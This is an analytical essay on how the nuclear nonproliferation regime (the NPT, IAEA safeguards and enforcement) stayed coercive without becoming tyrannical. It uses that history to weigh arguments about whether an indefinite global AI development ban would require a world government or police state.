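# The nuclear nonproliferation regime as a coercive prohibition that did not become tyrannical

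## The nuclear regime and the dispute over an AI ban

The nuclear nonproliferation regime consists of the treaties, inspections, export controls and penalties that governments use to try to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. Its central agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and governments back these inspections with sanctions and sometimes war.

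Almost every country belongs to the treaty. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, counts 191 members. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* counts 190, or 191 with North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and whose membership has been disputed since. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined.

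Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The others are India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not officially acknowledge its arsenal. In the 1960s, some forecasters expected 25 or 30 nuclear-armed states within twenty years. *NPT Tutorial*, teaching material from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, attributes much of the difference to the treaty, without which many other countries would probably have built weapons after 1970. Alliances also played a part, since countries under American or Soviet protection had less need for their own weapons.

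### The bargain

The treaty has two classes of member. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only five states qualify. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and no later test can change its class.

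Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state get them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons, or seek help in making them.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, which are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The safeguards cover all the uranium, plutonium and similar material in the country's peaceful nuclear work. Their "exclusive purpose" is to verify that the state is keeping its promise, and the IAEA must apply them in a way that avoids hampering the country's economic development. Article III also bars members from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to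 make it, unless safeguards cover the material.

In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states get two things. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all members to share equipment, materials and know-how. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline, and the treaty provides no inspectors to check compliance with it.

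The exchange is therefore lopsided, and the countries on the weaker side have complained about it for decades. In May 2026, during the treaty's eleventh Review Conference in New York, Iran's mission to the UN accused the United States of failing to comply with Articles I and VI for 56 years (Gokmen, 2026, *Iran says US not complying with nuclear non-proliferation treaty*). The mission also argued that the law sets no limit on how far a country may enrich uranium, provided the IAEA supervises the work. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations use uranium enriched to low levels, and bombs use uranium enriched to very high levels. The treaty's text contains no limit on enrichment, so members dispute how close to a weapon a peaceful programme may come.

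The NPT's unequal terms matter for any comparison with AI. The treaty bans the spread of nuclear weapons, but it never required the most powerful countries to give theirs up before others did. If it had, none of those countries might have joined.

### Duration and withdrawal

The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and on 11 May 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Article X lets any party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The departing state must give three months' notice to all the other parties and the UN Security Council, and must state which events it means. The state itself judges whether its reasons are good enough.

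North Korea is the only country to have announced that it was using this right, though Iran has discussed doing so. On 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to consider withdrawing, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). Iran was still a member at the time, and a withdrawal bill had been before parliament since late March.

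### The IAEA and the road to the Security Council

The IAEA was created in 1957, before the NPT. Its founding Statute commits it first to promoting the peaceful use of atomic energy and second to ensuring that its help serves no military purpose. The NPT added the job of verifying that non-nuclear-weapon states keep their promises.

All member states, 182 at present, sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year and gives each country one vote. It approves the budget and the appointment of the Director General, who heads the staff. A 35-seat Board of Governors makes most of the real decisions. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, plus the most advanced member of any region not represented among the ten. The General Conference elects the other 22, with seats reserved for each region. Each governor has one vote. Almost all decisions other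 than the budget need a simple majority of those present and voting, while the budget needs two thirds.

The Director General serves a four-year term under the Board's control. Staff may not take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets learned on the job, and the Statute requires the Agency to keep their number to a minimum. The Agency has no police or army, and it must respect "the sovereign rights of States", subject to the Statute and any agreement it has made with a state.

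Under Article XII.C of the Statute, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The wording is that the Board "shall" report, but in practice it has a good deal of freedom over timing, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out in an opinion article on the Iranian case.

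The Iran case shows how slow escalation can be. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that sending the finding to the Security Council required another resolution. The Board put off that step in September 2025, November 2025 and March 2026. On 9 September 2026 it voted to report Iran, for the first time in twenty years. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), 23 countries voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, eight abstained, and one could not vote because it had not paid its dues.

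The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and it can authorise force. A binding decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The five permanent members are also the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. ABC News judged new sanctions on Iran unlikely because Russia and China opposed the referral in Vienna.

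The inspectors cannot punish violations, and the Security Council, which can, often fails to agree. This makes the regime weak against a determined violator with a powerful friend, but it also prevents any single official or government from using the enforcement procedure against a country at will. Some coercion has taken place outside that procedure. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the June 2025 finding, and the United States soon joined in, without waiting for the Board to refer the matter to the Security Council. An account of how mild the regime has been must include what governments did in its name outside its rules.

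### Why the history has become a subject of dispute

Some people who fear advanced AI want governments to treat it roughly as they treat nuclear weapons, with an international prohibition on building systems beyond a set capability or scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates, have called for an indefinite global ban that would also cover computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Critics object that such a ban might itself be dangerous.

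The fullest early statement of the worry came from Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, written for an online debate among effective altruists. Barnett was concerned with legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed and predictable end. He put the chance of something like this at between 10% and 50%. A temporary pause might become lasting, as he thought had happened with nuclear power in Germany, where a three-month moratorium after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a complete phase-out. He also doubted that any company could soon prove an AI system safe, so a ban that required such proof before it could end would tend to be extended.

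Barnett's argument about tyranny starts from the reward for cheating. A country that broke the ban and built advanced AI alone could become enormously rich, perhaps richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, where the reward for not cooperating is much smaller. He inferred that a lasting ban would need very strong global coordination, "probably a world government", and possibly war against countries that refused to join.

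Barnett also expected training costs to fall until a great many people could afford to build dangerous systems. He thought progress in algorithms would be even harder to stop, since it comes from small experiments and published ideas. To stop it, such a government would need worldwide monitoring and a police force that suppressed what people ordinarily regard as free speech. To illustrate this, he borrowed a scene from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which every citizen must wear a "freedom tag", a device worn around the neck whose cameras and microphones feed monitoring stations around the clock. Barnett concluded that a global police state was "plausibly the only way" to sustain a pause for more than a few decades.

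He called this conclusion uncertain, said he was undecided about short pauses, and did not accuse advocates of wanting a police state. He would regard the police state as the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence came close to showing this.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the same debate, made a similar claim. She thought a worldwide pause was unlikely, but said that if one happened, the global government needed to enforce it would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny. She referred readers to Barnett for the detailed case.

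Bostrom returned to the question three years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper on when it would be best for people now alive to launch AI far beyond human ability. The paper lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. In one, governments create a strong control apparatus to enforce the pause and the future shifts in a "more totalitarian direction". In another, countries accuse one another of cheating and end up in conflict. Bostrom presents these as possibilities, without estimating how likely each one is, and gives the totalitarian one two sentences, so the argument depends mostly on Barnett's essay.

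Supporters of a ban have given different answers. One commenter under Barnett's essay thought global totalitarianism extremely unlikely with or without a pause, because people and states would almost certainly give up the pause first. Barnett replied that roughly a quarter of humanity already lives in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states were among the most powerful of the last century. His reply shows that totalitarian government is a realistic possibility within countries, but it is weaker evidence that dozens of rival governments would accept one set of rulers for the sake of an AI treaty.

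Another answer, raised in an online discussion of Bostrom's list, appeals to the nuclear record. Governments control nuclear material, along with chemical and biological weapons, and this has not led to global totalitarianism; controlling large data centres is, for now, no harder. Barnett's essay recounts that between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, until then famous for his pacifism, argued that the way to avoid nuclear annihilation was to threaten Moscow with a nuclear strike unless it accepted a world government. Barnett tells the story as a warning against letting fear of a technology lead to extreme remedies. But Russell was also wrong that the remedy was necessary, since sovereign states agreed to a set of treaties instead. Barnett's claim that a lasting AI ban would probably need a world government is open to the same doubt.

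Put as an argument that one can test, the nuclear reply has four premises:

1. The nonproliferation regime coerces states and inspects them intrusively.
2. It did not become tyrannical: it did not acquire power over matters unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as who governs or what people may say, free of accountability, consent or any way to refuse.
3. Identifiable features of the regime explain why it did not.
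4. An AI ban could have those features.

Each premise matters to the argument. If the regime had coerced hardly anyone, its mildness would not reassure people who fear a stricter ban. If people in Iraq or Iran could fairly call it tyrannical, the example would support those fears. The third premise is needed because a regime that stayed within bounds for half a century by luck would offer little guidance to anyone designing another.

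There are three obvious possible explanations for why the nuclear regime did not become tyrannical. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material (highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium), so inspectors can monitor a few kinds of plant and leave the rest of society alone. The IAEA deals with governments, and only governments act on people and firms. Its written mandate covers only nuclear matters. A fourth possibility is that the regime could survive failures. It continued after North Korea withdrew, and even though India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

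Barnett can accept the first three premises and keep his position, because he does not claim that every international ban leads to a police state. His argument depends on the size of the reward for defecting from an AI ban and how easily the means to do so would spread. Most members of the NPT gave up a weapon they had little prospect of using, and they kept the right to nuclear electricity. Under an AI ban, they would have to forgo what might be the largest source of wealth available to them. If one successful defector is enough to defeat the purpose of the ban, its enforcers have a reason, which nuclear inspectors never had, to search everywhere.

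## What would count as a tyrannical prohibition

Matthew Barnett feared that a lasting AI ban would lead to tyranny, and the usual reply is that nuclear controls did not. The nuclear record cannot support either side until they agree on what tyranny is. Almost every law carries the threat of a penalty, and many allow inspections of private buildings, so threats and inspections alone cannot make a prohibition tyrannical.

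### Coercion, inspection, domination and control

Coercion means making someone do something, or refrain from it, by threatening or imposing a penalty. Parking fines and naval blockades are both coercive. Verification means gathering evidence about whether someone keeps a rule or a promise. It becomes intrusive when inspectors enter places or read records that the owner would otherwise keep closed. A country that accepts nuclear safeguards opens part of its industry to foreign scrutiny and risks exposing commercial secrets, as the political scientist Nina Tannenwald points out in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. Coercion and intrusive verification often go together, but either can occur without the other. A company may invite auditors in to win customers' trust, and a government can impose sanctions without inspecting anything.

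Domination is harder to define. The most influential account is the philosopher Philip Pettit's. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, he says that one party dominates another so far as it has "the capacity to interfere", on an arbitrary basis, in some of the other's choices. It need not use the capacity. A slave whose master is kind and never gives an order is still a slave, because the master could change his mind tomorrow. Pettit's followers object to the common liberal view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that the mere presence of someone who could interfere compromises freedom. Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". Power stops being domination when something outside the holder's own will checks it, and the holder's good character does not count as a check.

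Pettit's definition of domination may be too broad. A mugger can interfere with a passer-by at will, but their relation hardly resembles that of master and slave. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* uses this case to argue that Pettit's idea either covers far too much or becomes the ordinary idea of interference. The objection matters for international politics, where almost any country could harm a weaker neighbour if it chose. It therefore seems sensible to reserve the word for lasting positions of uncontrolled power.

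A prohibition becomes tyrannical when its enforcer has general political control, meaning power over matters unrelated to the thing prohibited, and the people under it have no effective way to hold the enforcer accountable, consent or refuse. Domination can exist without general political control. An official who can refuse fishing permits on a whim, with no appeal, dominates the fishermen in one part of their lives but has no power over how they vote.

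### Five questions

Five questions help to show where a particular prohibition falls:

1. What conduct does it cover?
2. Does the enforcer act on states, or directly on persons and firms?
3. Who can refuse to take part, or veto enforcement?
4. Who holds the enforcer to account?
5. Can the enforcer enlarge its own powers?

The question about conduct tests for general political control. The questions about refusal, accountability and growth concern the outside checks Pettit requires. All five are about what the enforcer could do, so a record of mild behaviour does not answer them.

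A customs inspection is coercive and intrusive without being tyrannical. Officers act directly on persons by opening their luggage, and they can seize goods or start a prosecution. But they may look only for taxable or forbidden goods at a border. Travellers can leave those goods at home, courts hear complaints, and only a legislature can lengthen the list. Direct action on persons is therefore not tyrannical in itself, although it makes these safeguards more important.

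The answers are the opposite for a military occupation. The occupying army can control curfews, courts and newspapers, and often who may hold office. It has power over every resident, and few can leave. Its commander answers to a government the residents did not elect, and he can widen his own authority by issuing another order. International law limits what he may do, but the residents usually have no court that can enforce those limits. The answers would be the same for a lenient commander as for a harsh one, which is Pettit's point about the kind master. Barnett's imagined police state would fail on the same counts.

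### The nonproliferation regime under the test

The nuclear regime's rules cover weapons and the means of making them, and its inspectors have no authority over elections, newspapers or wages. The penalties reach much further, because governments that cut off a country's trade to stop a weapons programme also hurt shopkeepers and hospital patients who had no part in it.

Because the IAEA deals with governments, a scientist or firm that breaks nuclear rules faces the same police and courts as for any other offence, however good or bad those are.

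States can stay out of the treaty or leave it, but they face consequences that depend on how much other countries want good relations with them. The United States had a thirty-year practice of not trading in nuclear goods with countries outside the NPT, but it made an exception for India. Tannenwald attributes the change to American hopes of selling reactors and strengthening strategic ties. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries founded mainly in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974, also had to waive its own rule. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it.

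Accountability varies by enforcer. The IAEA's inspectors ultimately answer to its Board, but the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against themselves or their friends. Governments that bomb a nuclear plant without the Council's authority, as Israel and the United States did in Iran, may face protests, but the regime cannot penalise them.

The IAEA's powers have grown, though it cannot widen its own mandate alone. At one NPT review conference, nonaligned countries would not agree to the stronger inspections that the nuclear powers wanted. Powerful states have extended the rules in other ways. In a civil nuclear agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates permanently gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two routes to bomb material. Advocates of nonproliferation called this the "gold standard" for later agreements, although the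 NPT forbids neither activity. South Korea resisted similar limits, so the United States could not impose the new rule on everyone.

The IAEA therefore does fairly well by these criteria. The powerful states behind it do worse on accountability and growth, but in most countries they have not used the regime to take over unrelated matters of government. The main exception is the occupation of Iraq after the 2003 invasion. The regime as a whole is not tyrannical on the definition used here, though it may let some states dominate others, as its critics have long argued.

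### The charge of nuclear apartheid

In May 1998 India carried out five nuclear tests. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended them that autumn in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998). He argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty arbitrarily divided the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. If nuclear weapons made the five recognised powers safer, he saw no reason why they would not do the same for India. If deterrence worked in the West, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?"

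Singh added that nuclear powers protected many countries that had no nuclear weapons of their own. He counted Europe, the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia among the protected places, and thought that only Africa and southern Asia were left out. He called these unequal standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". He also complained that nuclear powers faced no penalty for helping others build weapons, and accused China of helping Pakistan.

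Singh's case relied heavily on the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995. Until then, he wrote, India could live with being able to build weapons without openly building them, because the treaty had a fixed term. The extension seemed to him to make five countries' arsenals permanently legitimate. He also objected to the 1996 test-ban treaty, which could come into force only if India and 43 other countries signed it, and called that clause coercive. The clause did put pressure on India, but it also gave India a veto over the treaty.

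Others had reached similar conclusions by studying how people in the West talk about the bomb. Hugh Gusterson's *Orientalism and the Arms Race* (1991) examined how "we" speak about Third World countries that seek the weapons "we" already have. Orientalism here means treating Eastern societies as the irrational opposite of Western ones. According to Inkstick's *Oriental Is for Rugs Not for Foreign Policy*, Gusterson's later work found that arguments against proliferation presented "us" as responsible and "them" as unstable. If he is right, prejudice helps decide which countries other governments trust with dangerous technology, which would make those governments' power arbitrary.

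The pattern of permissions fits this account only in part. Japan enriches uranium and reprocesses fuel with American approval, while South Korea pressed for permission to do both but got it for neither. South Korean leaders thought this deeply unfair. Race or culture alone cannot explain why Washington treated two close East Asian allies so differently, but the difference shows how much depended on American discretion.

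Some scholars also criticise what they call the "nonproliferation complex", the government agencies, think tanks, charities and university programmes that work to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that it depends on money from powerful governments and Western foundations, and so avoids confronting the nuclear powers about their own weapons. They also think it supplies a permanent excuse for war. Because the treaty lets members have civilian nuclear technology, some country's reactors or enrichment plants will always look suspicious, and a government that wants to attack that country can say it is stopping proliferation, a goal that hardly anyone opposes. By their account, few prominent members of the complex openly opposed the invasion of Iraq.

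The critics concede that the American and British governments had other reasons for invading, and that few people in Washington or London demanded serious action when North Korea actually acquired a bomb. Nonproliferation was a justification for the war, though it is harder to show that it was a cause. But a regime that regularly gave strong states a respectable reason to attack weak ones would be dangerous whatever their real motives.

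Article VI's promise on disarmament underlies all these complaints. Members made it more specific in 1995, when they named the elimination of nuclear weapons as a goal, and again in 2000, when they agreed on thirteen steps towards it. In 2005 the United States and other nuclear powers refused to acknowledge those steps as an obligation. Tannenwald notes that the Security Council enforces nonproliferation but has no similar task for disarmament, and that the nuclear powers have rejected proposals for formal monitoring of their progress. Safeguards are compulsory for countries without nuclear weapons but voluntary for the five recognised nuclear powers. By the time she wrote in 2013, Russia and the United States had made large cuts since the Cold War, but both were modernising the weapons that remained. In her view, a system meant to lead to a disarmed world had become a way of managing the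 existing order for the benefit of the nuclear powers.

### Replies to the charge

In *Just and Unjust Proliferation* (2020), the political scientist Gary Bass takes the complaint seriously but rejects the conclusion that every country is entitled to the bomb. If having nuclear weapons is wrong, one country's wrong does not excuse another's. Societies already restrict who may have dangerous things such as morphine, and nobody thinks that one person's owning a flamethrower gives the neighbours a right to own one too. A rule of equal access would also have no obvious stopping point. Soon after its first test in 1964, China offered to help Indonesia get the bomb.

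Bass also asks whether a bomb is worth having. He imagines that the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed each other during the Cuban missile crisis, after stopping a third country, for openly racist reasons, from getting the bomb. That country's people would have good reason to resent the racism, but they would hardly wish they had shared the superpowers' fate. He thinks the remedy for a racist world order is fairer treatment by powerful countries, and that more bombs would do nothing to reduce poverty.

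These replies are good arguments against a right to proliferate, but much weaker as a defence of the regime. A public authority can revoke a doctor's licence to prescribe morphine, but no authority can revoke the status of the five recognised nuclear powers. Under the standard Bass proposes, a state may arm only in self-defence against an extreme threat, after exhausting the alternatives, and must then work to disarm quickly. He concludes that the present distribution of nuclear weapons fails this standard.

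A more direct defence is that countries without nuclear weapons also gain security from the treaty, because a country that gives up the bomb gets some assurance that its neighbours have too. Graham and Shaw (1998) connect the indefinite extension with the view that more nuclear-armed states would harm international security. Thomas Graham led the American effort to secure the extension, so he was not neutral. But Tannenwald, who is far more critical, also finds that most states still think a nonproliferation regime serves their national interest.

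Members also bargained in 1995. Arab states would not let the extension pass without a vote until the conference adopted a resolution calling on all states in the Middle East, including Israel, to join the treaty. They had enough power to get the resolution adopted but not to have it carried out, and a regional conference on the subject, planned for 2012, did not take place.

Some critics doubt that fairness was India's real concern. Responding to the tests, a writer in the South Asian magazine Himal argued that India was militarily more secure in 1998 than it had been a decade earlier, and that talk of fighting nuclear apartheid did not explain its decision. India later gave this view some support by accepting an exception for itself that left the general rule in place. But one government's motives do not settle whether the complaint is true. Many countries that have never sought the bomb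 make the same complaint, and Tannenwald thinks it makes them reluctant to accept stronger safeguards.

The regime's unfairness may also have helped keep it mild. During the Cold War, neither superpower would have disarmed without near certainty that the other had too. Some of the regime's harshest critics argue that only a world government could have provided that certainty, since a handful of hidden missiles would let a cheat dictate terms to everyone else. If so, an equal ban on nuclear weapons would have needed the kind of authority Barnett fears, and the NPT avoided it by leaving the strongest states armed. This is conjecture, because nobody has tried universal nuclear disarmament. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons do bind all their members equally without a world government, though a cheat would gain much less from breaking them. A global AI ban would also bind the strongest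 countries, so it would raise the same question of whether an equal ban needs a world government.

### Dominated states and free persons

In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), Pettit applies his idea to peoples as well as individuals. He describes a world in which no state dominates its own members, and no people is dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational company. One condition can hold without the other. A country may have to give up enrichment because a stronger one insists, while its citizens still choose their government and publish what they like. A country may also escape outside pressure and treat its own people terribly. Bass warns that nuclear weapons can protect a repressive government from foreign pressure over human rights. A state's resistance to domination by other states can therefore make its tyranny over its own people more secure.

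Pettit's view of where the danger lies also fits the nuclear case quite well. According to an article in E-International Relations, he thinks that states can control international agencies fairly effectively, but that those agencies cannot restrain states with greater wealth, diplomatic influence or strategic advantages. The IAEA's members can control it. The harder problem is the United States and the other permanent members of the Security Council, which can use the Agency's findings or ignore its procedures as it suits them.

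The separation between states and persons has limits. In *What is a Free State?*, Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni argue that injustice within countries is connected to injustice between them. Nuclear sanctions are an example, because they put pressure on a government but much of the harm falls on ordinary people. This harm is serious and may be unjust without being tyranny over those people. It becomes tyranny when the outside power uses its position to decide how they live and who rules them, and they have no effective way to refuse or hold it to account.

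### One regime and no control case

Scarce material, enforcement through governments, a limited mandate, the rivalry between the superpowers and their alliances with other countries might each have kept the regime within bounds. All were present from the start, so their effects are hard to separate. Historians cannot rerun the years since 1970 with a broader treaty or with inspectors free to search private homes, and the treaties on chemical and biological weapons differ from the nuclear treaty in too many ways to serve as a control.

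The best available substitute is to compare cases within the nuclear regime. If enforcement through states protects ordinary people, for instance, the worst abuses should have come where outsiders bypassed or replaced the local government. A few such comparisons can make an explanation more or less plausible, but they don't show how likely a regime for a different technology would be to turn out the same way.

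## Fissile material as the point of control

One proposed explanation for the regime's mildness is that fissile material is a chokepoint, a scarce and detectable input that every nuclear weapon requires. If some weapons could be made without it, the controls would miss them. Inspectors would have to search far more of ordinary life if the material were common or left no trace.

### Why every bomb needs it

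A nuclear explosion is a very fast chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further atoms. Few kinds of atom can sustain this, and nearly all nuclear weapons have relied on two of them, uranium-235 and plutonium-239. A few rarer materials could also work, but making them takes the same sort of reactors and chemical plants as making plutonium.

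Hydrogen bombs get much of their power from fusing light atoms, but they need a fission explosion to start the fusion. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, suggest that AI tools could one day help established nuclear powers develop a "pure-fusion" warhead with no fission stage. Nobody has built one, but if somebody did, controlling fissile material would no longer cover every route to a nuclear weapon.

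Uranium is fairly common in the earth's crust, but only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The two are chemically almost identical, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them at any useful rate. Enrichment plants instead turn the uranium into a gas and separate its molecules by weight, which differs by less than 1%. Each machine raises the concentration of uranium-235 only slightly, so the plant passes the gas through many of them in sequence. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3% to 5% uranium-235. The IAEA classes anything at 20% or above as highly enriched, and weapons programmes usually aim for about 90%.

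Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it comes out in spent fuel radioactive enough to kill anyone who stands beside it unprotected. To extract the plutonium, a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in acid and separates the elements by remote control behind thick shielding.

Much of the difficulty of building a nuclear weapon lies in producing the fissile material. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, spent more than four fifths of its money on Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the enriched uranium and plutonium. About 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

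A government could buy or steal fissile material instead of producing it. The world has more than a thousand tonnes of highly enriched uranium and several hundred tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of it belongs to the nuclear-armed states, and the IAEA inspects very little of that share. Control over fissile material therefore depends on those states guarding their own stocks.

Fissile material is also hard to produce in secret. Reactors give off heat that satellites can detect, reprocessing releases the radioactive gas krypton-85, and enrichment plants shed microscopic particles of uranium. A weapon can later be assembled in small laboratories, as Allison and Herzog point out, and this work gives outsiders much less to notice. Monitoring has therefore long concentrated on the material. If a state gets enough of it unobserved, inspectors may not get another good chance to stop that state.

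### How safeguards work

Safeguards compare what a government says it has with what inspectors find.

A non-nuclear-weapon state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, along with the design of each plant that handles it. It then reports changes, such as a shipment of fuel. Each state needs a national accounting office to do this. Inspectors visit plants to check that they match their drawings, sometimes during construction. Madden (2026), an IAEA safeguards evaluator, writes in *Viewpoint* that designers can save trouble by planning for inspection early, since adding equipment to a finished plant is expensive.

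**Material accounting.** Inspectors treat a plant rather like a bank whose currency is uranium or plutonium. At the end of each accounting period they work out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, separates 8,000 kg, ships out 7,900 kg and has 390 kg left. The material unaccounted for is 300 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 390 = 10 kg. Plutonium sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, and every measurement is slightly wrong, so a plant will often show a small loss, and sometimes a small gain, even when nobody has stolen anything.

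Nuclear material is easiest to account for when it comes in separate items, such as the fuel assemblies an inspector can count at an ordinary power station. Accounting is harder at plants that handle uranium or plutonium as gas, liquid or powder, because it depends on weighing and chemical analysis. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes routine statistical reports on every such plant that holds or processes more than one significant quantity. A significant quantity is the IAEA's planning figure for the amount of material that could be enough for one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

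Inspectors use seals and cameras so that they don't have to keep recounting the same material. They put a seal on a container or door, and if the seal is broken, they measure the material again. Cameras record movement around the material between visits. Neither prevents theft, but both make it hard to remove something without leaving evidence. The IAEA has begun to use lasers that detect anyone entering a storage area, and it has approved image-recognition software at seven facilities in Canada to speed up the review of camera footage. These systems matter most when inspectors cannot visit, as at some Ukrainian plants during the war.

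IAEA inspectors compare a plant's records with the state's reports, count items, measure radiation and take samples. They can check spent fuel under water by the blue glow it produces. They visit more often when the state could turn the material into a weapon more quickly. The IAEA also maps each state's possible routes to a bomb and sorts them by whether they would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. It pays most attention to short routes and sensitive materials. After the 2025 attacks, the IAEA (2026) told Iran that it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

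States that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement based on a 1997 model, must supply more information and admit inspectors to more places. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice of these visits, and sometimes only two hours'.

**Environmental sampling.** Accounting can show that declared material is missing, but it cannot find an undeclared plant. To look for one, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send the dust to laboratories, which can identify single particles of uranium and measure their enrichment. The IAEA uses its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, Austria, and a network of 26 others. Some of these laboratories can estimate a particle's age. Governments have tried to clean buildings thoroughly enough to defeat these tests, but doing so is difficult.

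### Two calculations

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the attacks, as Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported. The significant quantity counts only the uranium-235, so the sum has two steps:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

Iran therefore had about ten bombs' worth by the IAEA's measure, assuming all of the stock was enriched to 60%. It would probably have enriched the uranium further before using it in a weapon. The stock would fit in a few dozen containers, each small enough to move by car. Inspectors need to know where such material is, and they have had no access to it since June 2025.

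A large plutonium plant presents a different problem. Imagine one that separates 8 tonnes a year, roughly the capacity for which Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho, and suppose that its operators can measure the plutonium to within 1%, the accuracy the IAEA expects of reprocessing:

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

80 kg ÷ 8 kg = 10 significant quantities

The uncertainty in one year's accounts at such a plant equals ten bombs' worth of plutonium, so the 10 kg missing in the earlier example would fall within the margin of error.

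If 80 kg is the standard deviation, inspectors who want no more than a 5% chance of accusing an honest operator must ignore any discrepancy below about 1.65 × 80 = 132 kg. To have a 95% chance of detecting a theft, they would need the amount stolen to exceed this threshold by another 132 kg. They could therefore reliably detect only thefts of at least about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities, from the accounts.

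More frequent accounting helps, because in a month the plant would separate about 670 kg, and 1% of that is less than 7 kg. But a scale that always reads slightly low makes the same error every month, and somebody could use that error to conceal the removal of a little plutonium each time. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, instruments that monitor the process as it runs, and their own presence at the plant.

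In 2003 Japanese officials acknowledged a cumulative discrepancy of about 206 kg in the plutonium accounts of the Tokai reprocessing plant, roughly 3% of the plutonium it had separated over 25 years. They later reduced the figure to 59 kg, after allowing for waste and radioactive decay. Nobody found evidence of theft, but for years inspectors could not have ruled it out from the accounts alone.

### The size of the inspected world

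In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verification visits, took nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also bought more than 2,800 satellite images. The visits covered a little over 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to the Egyptian news site Sada Elbalad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. That averages about two visits per site, but a few sensitive plants get many and most sites get hardly any.

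The verification budget is also modest. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, out of an operating budget of €436.1 million. The verification allotment is less than a twentieth of what New York City spends on its police, though donations from member states add to it.

A few hundred inspectors do the fieldwork. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they spent over 14,000 calendar days at sites in 2023, which is an average of about 38 inspectors in the field worldwide each day.

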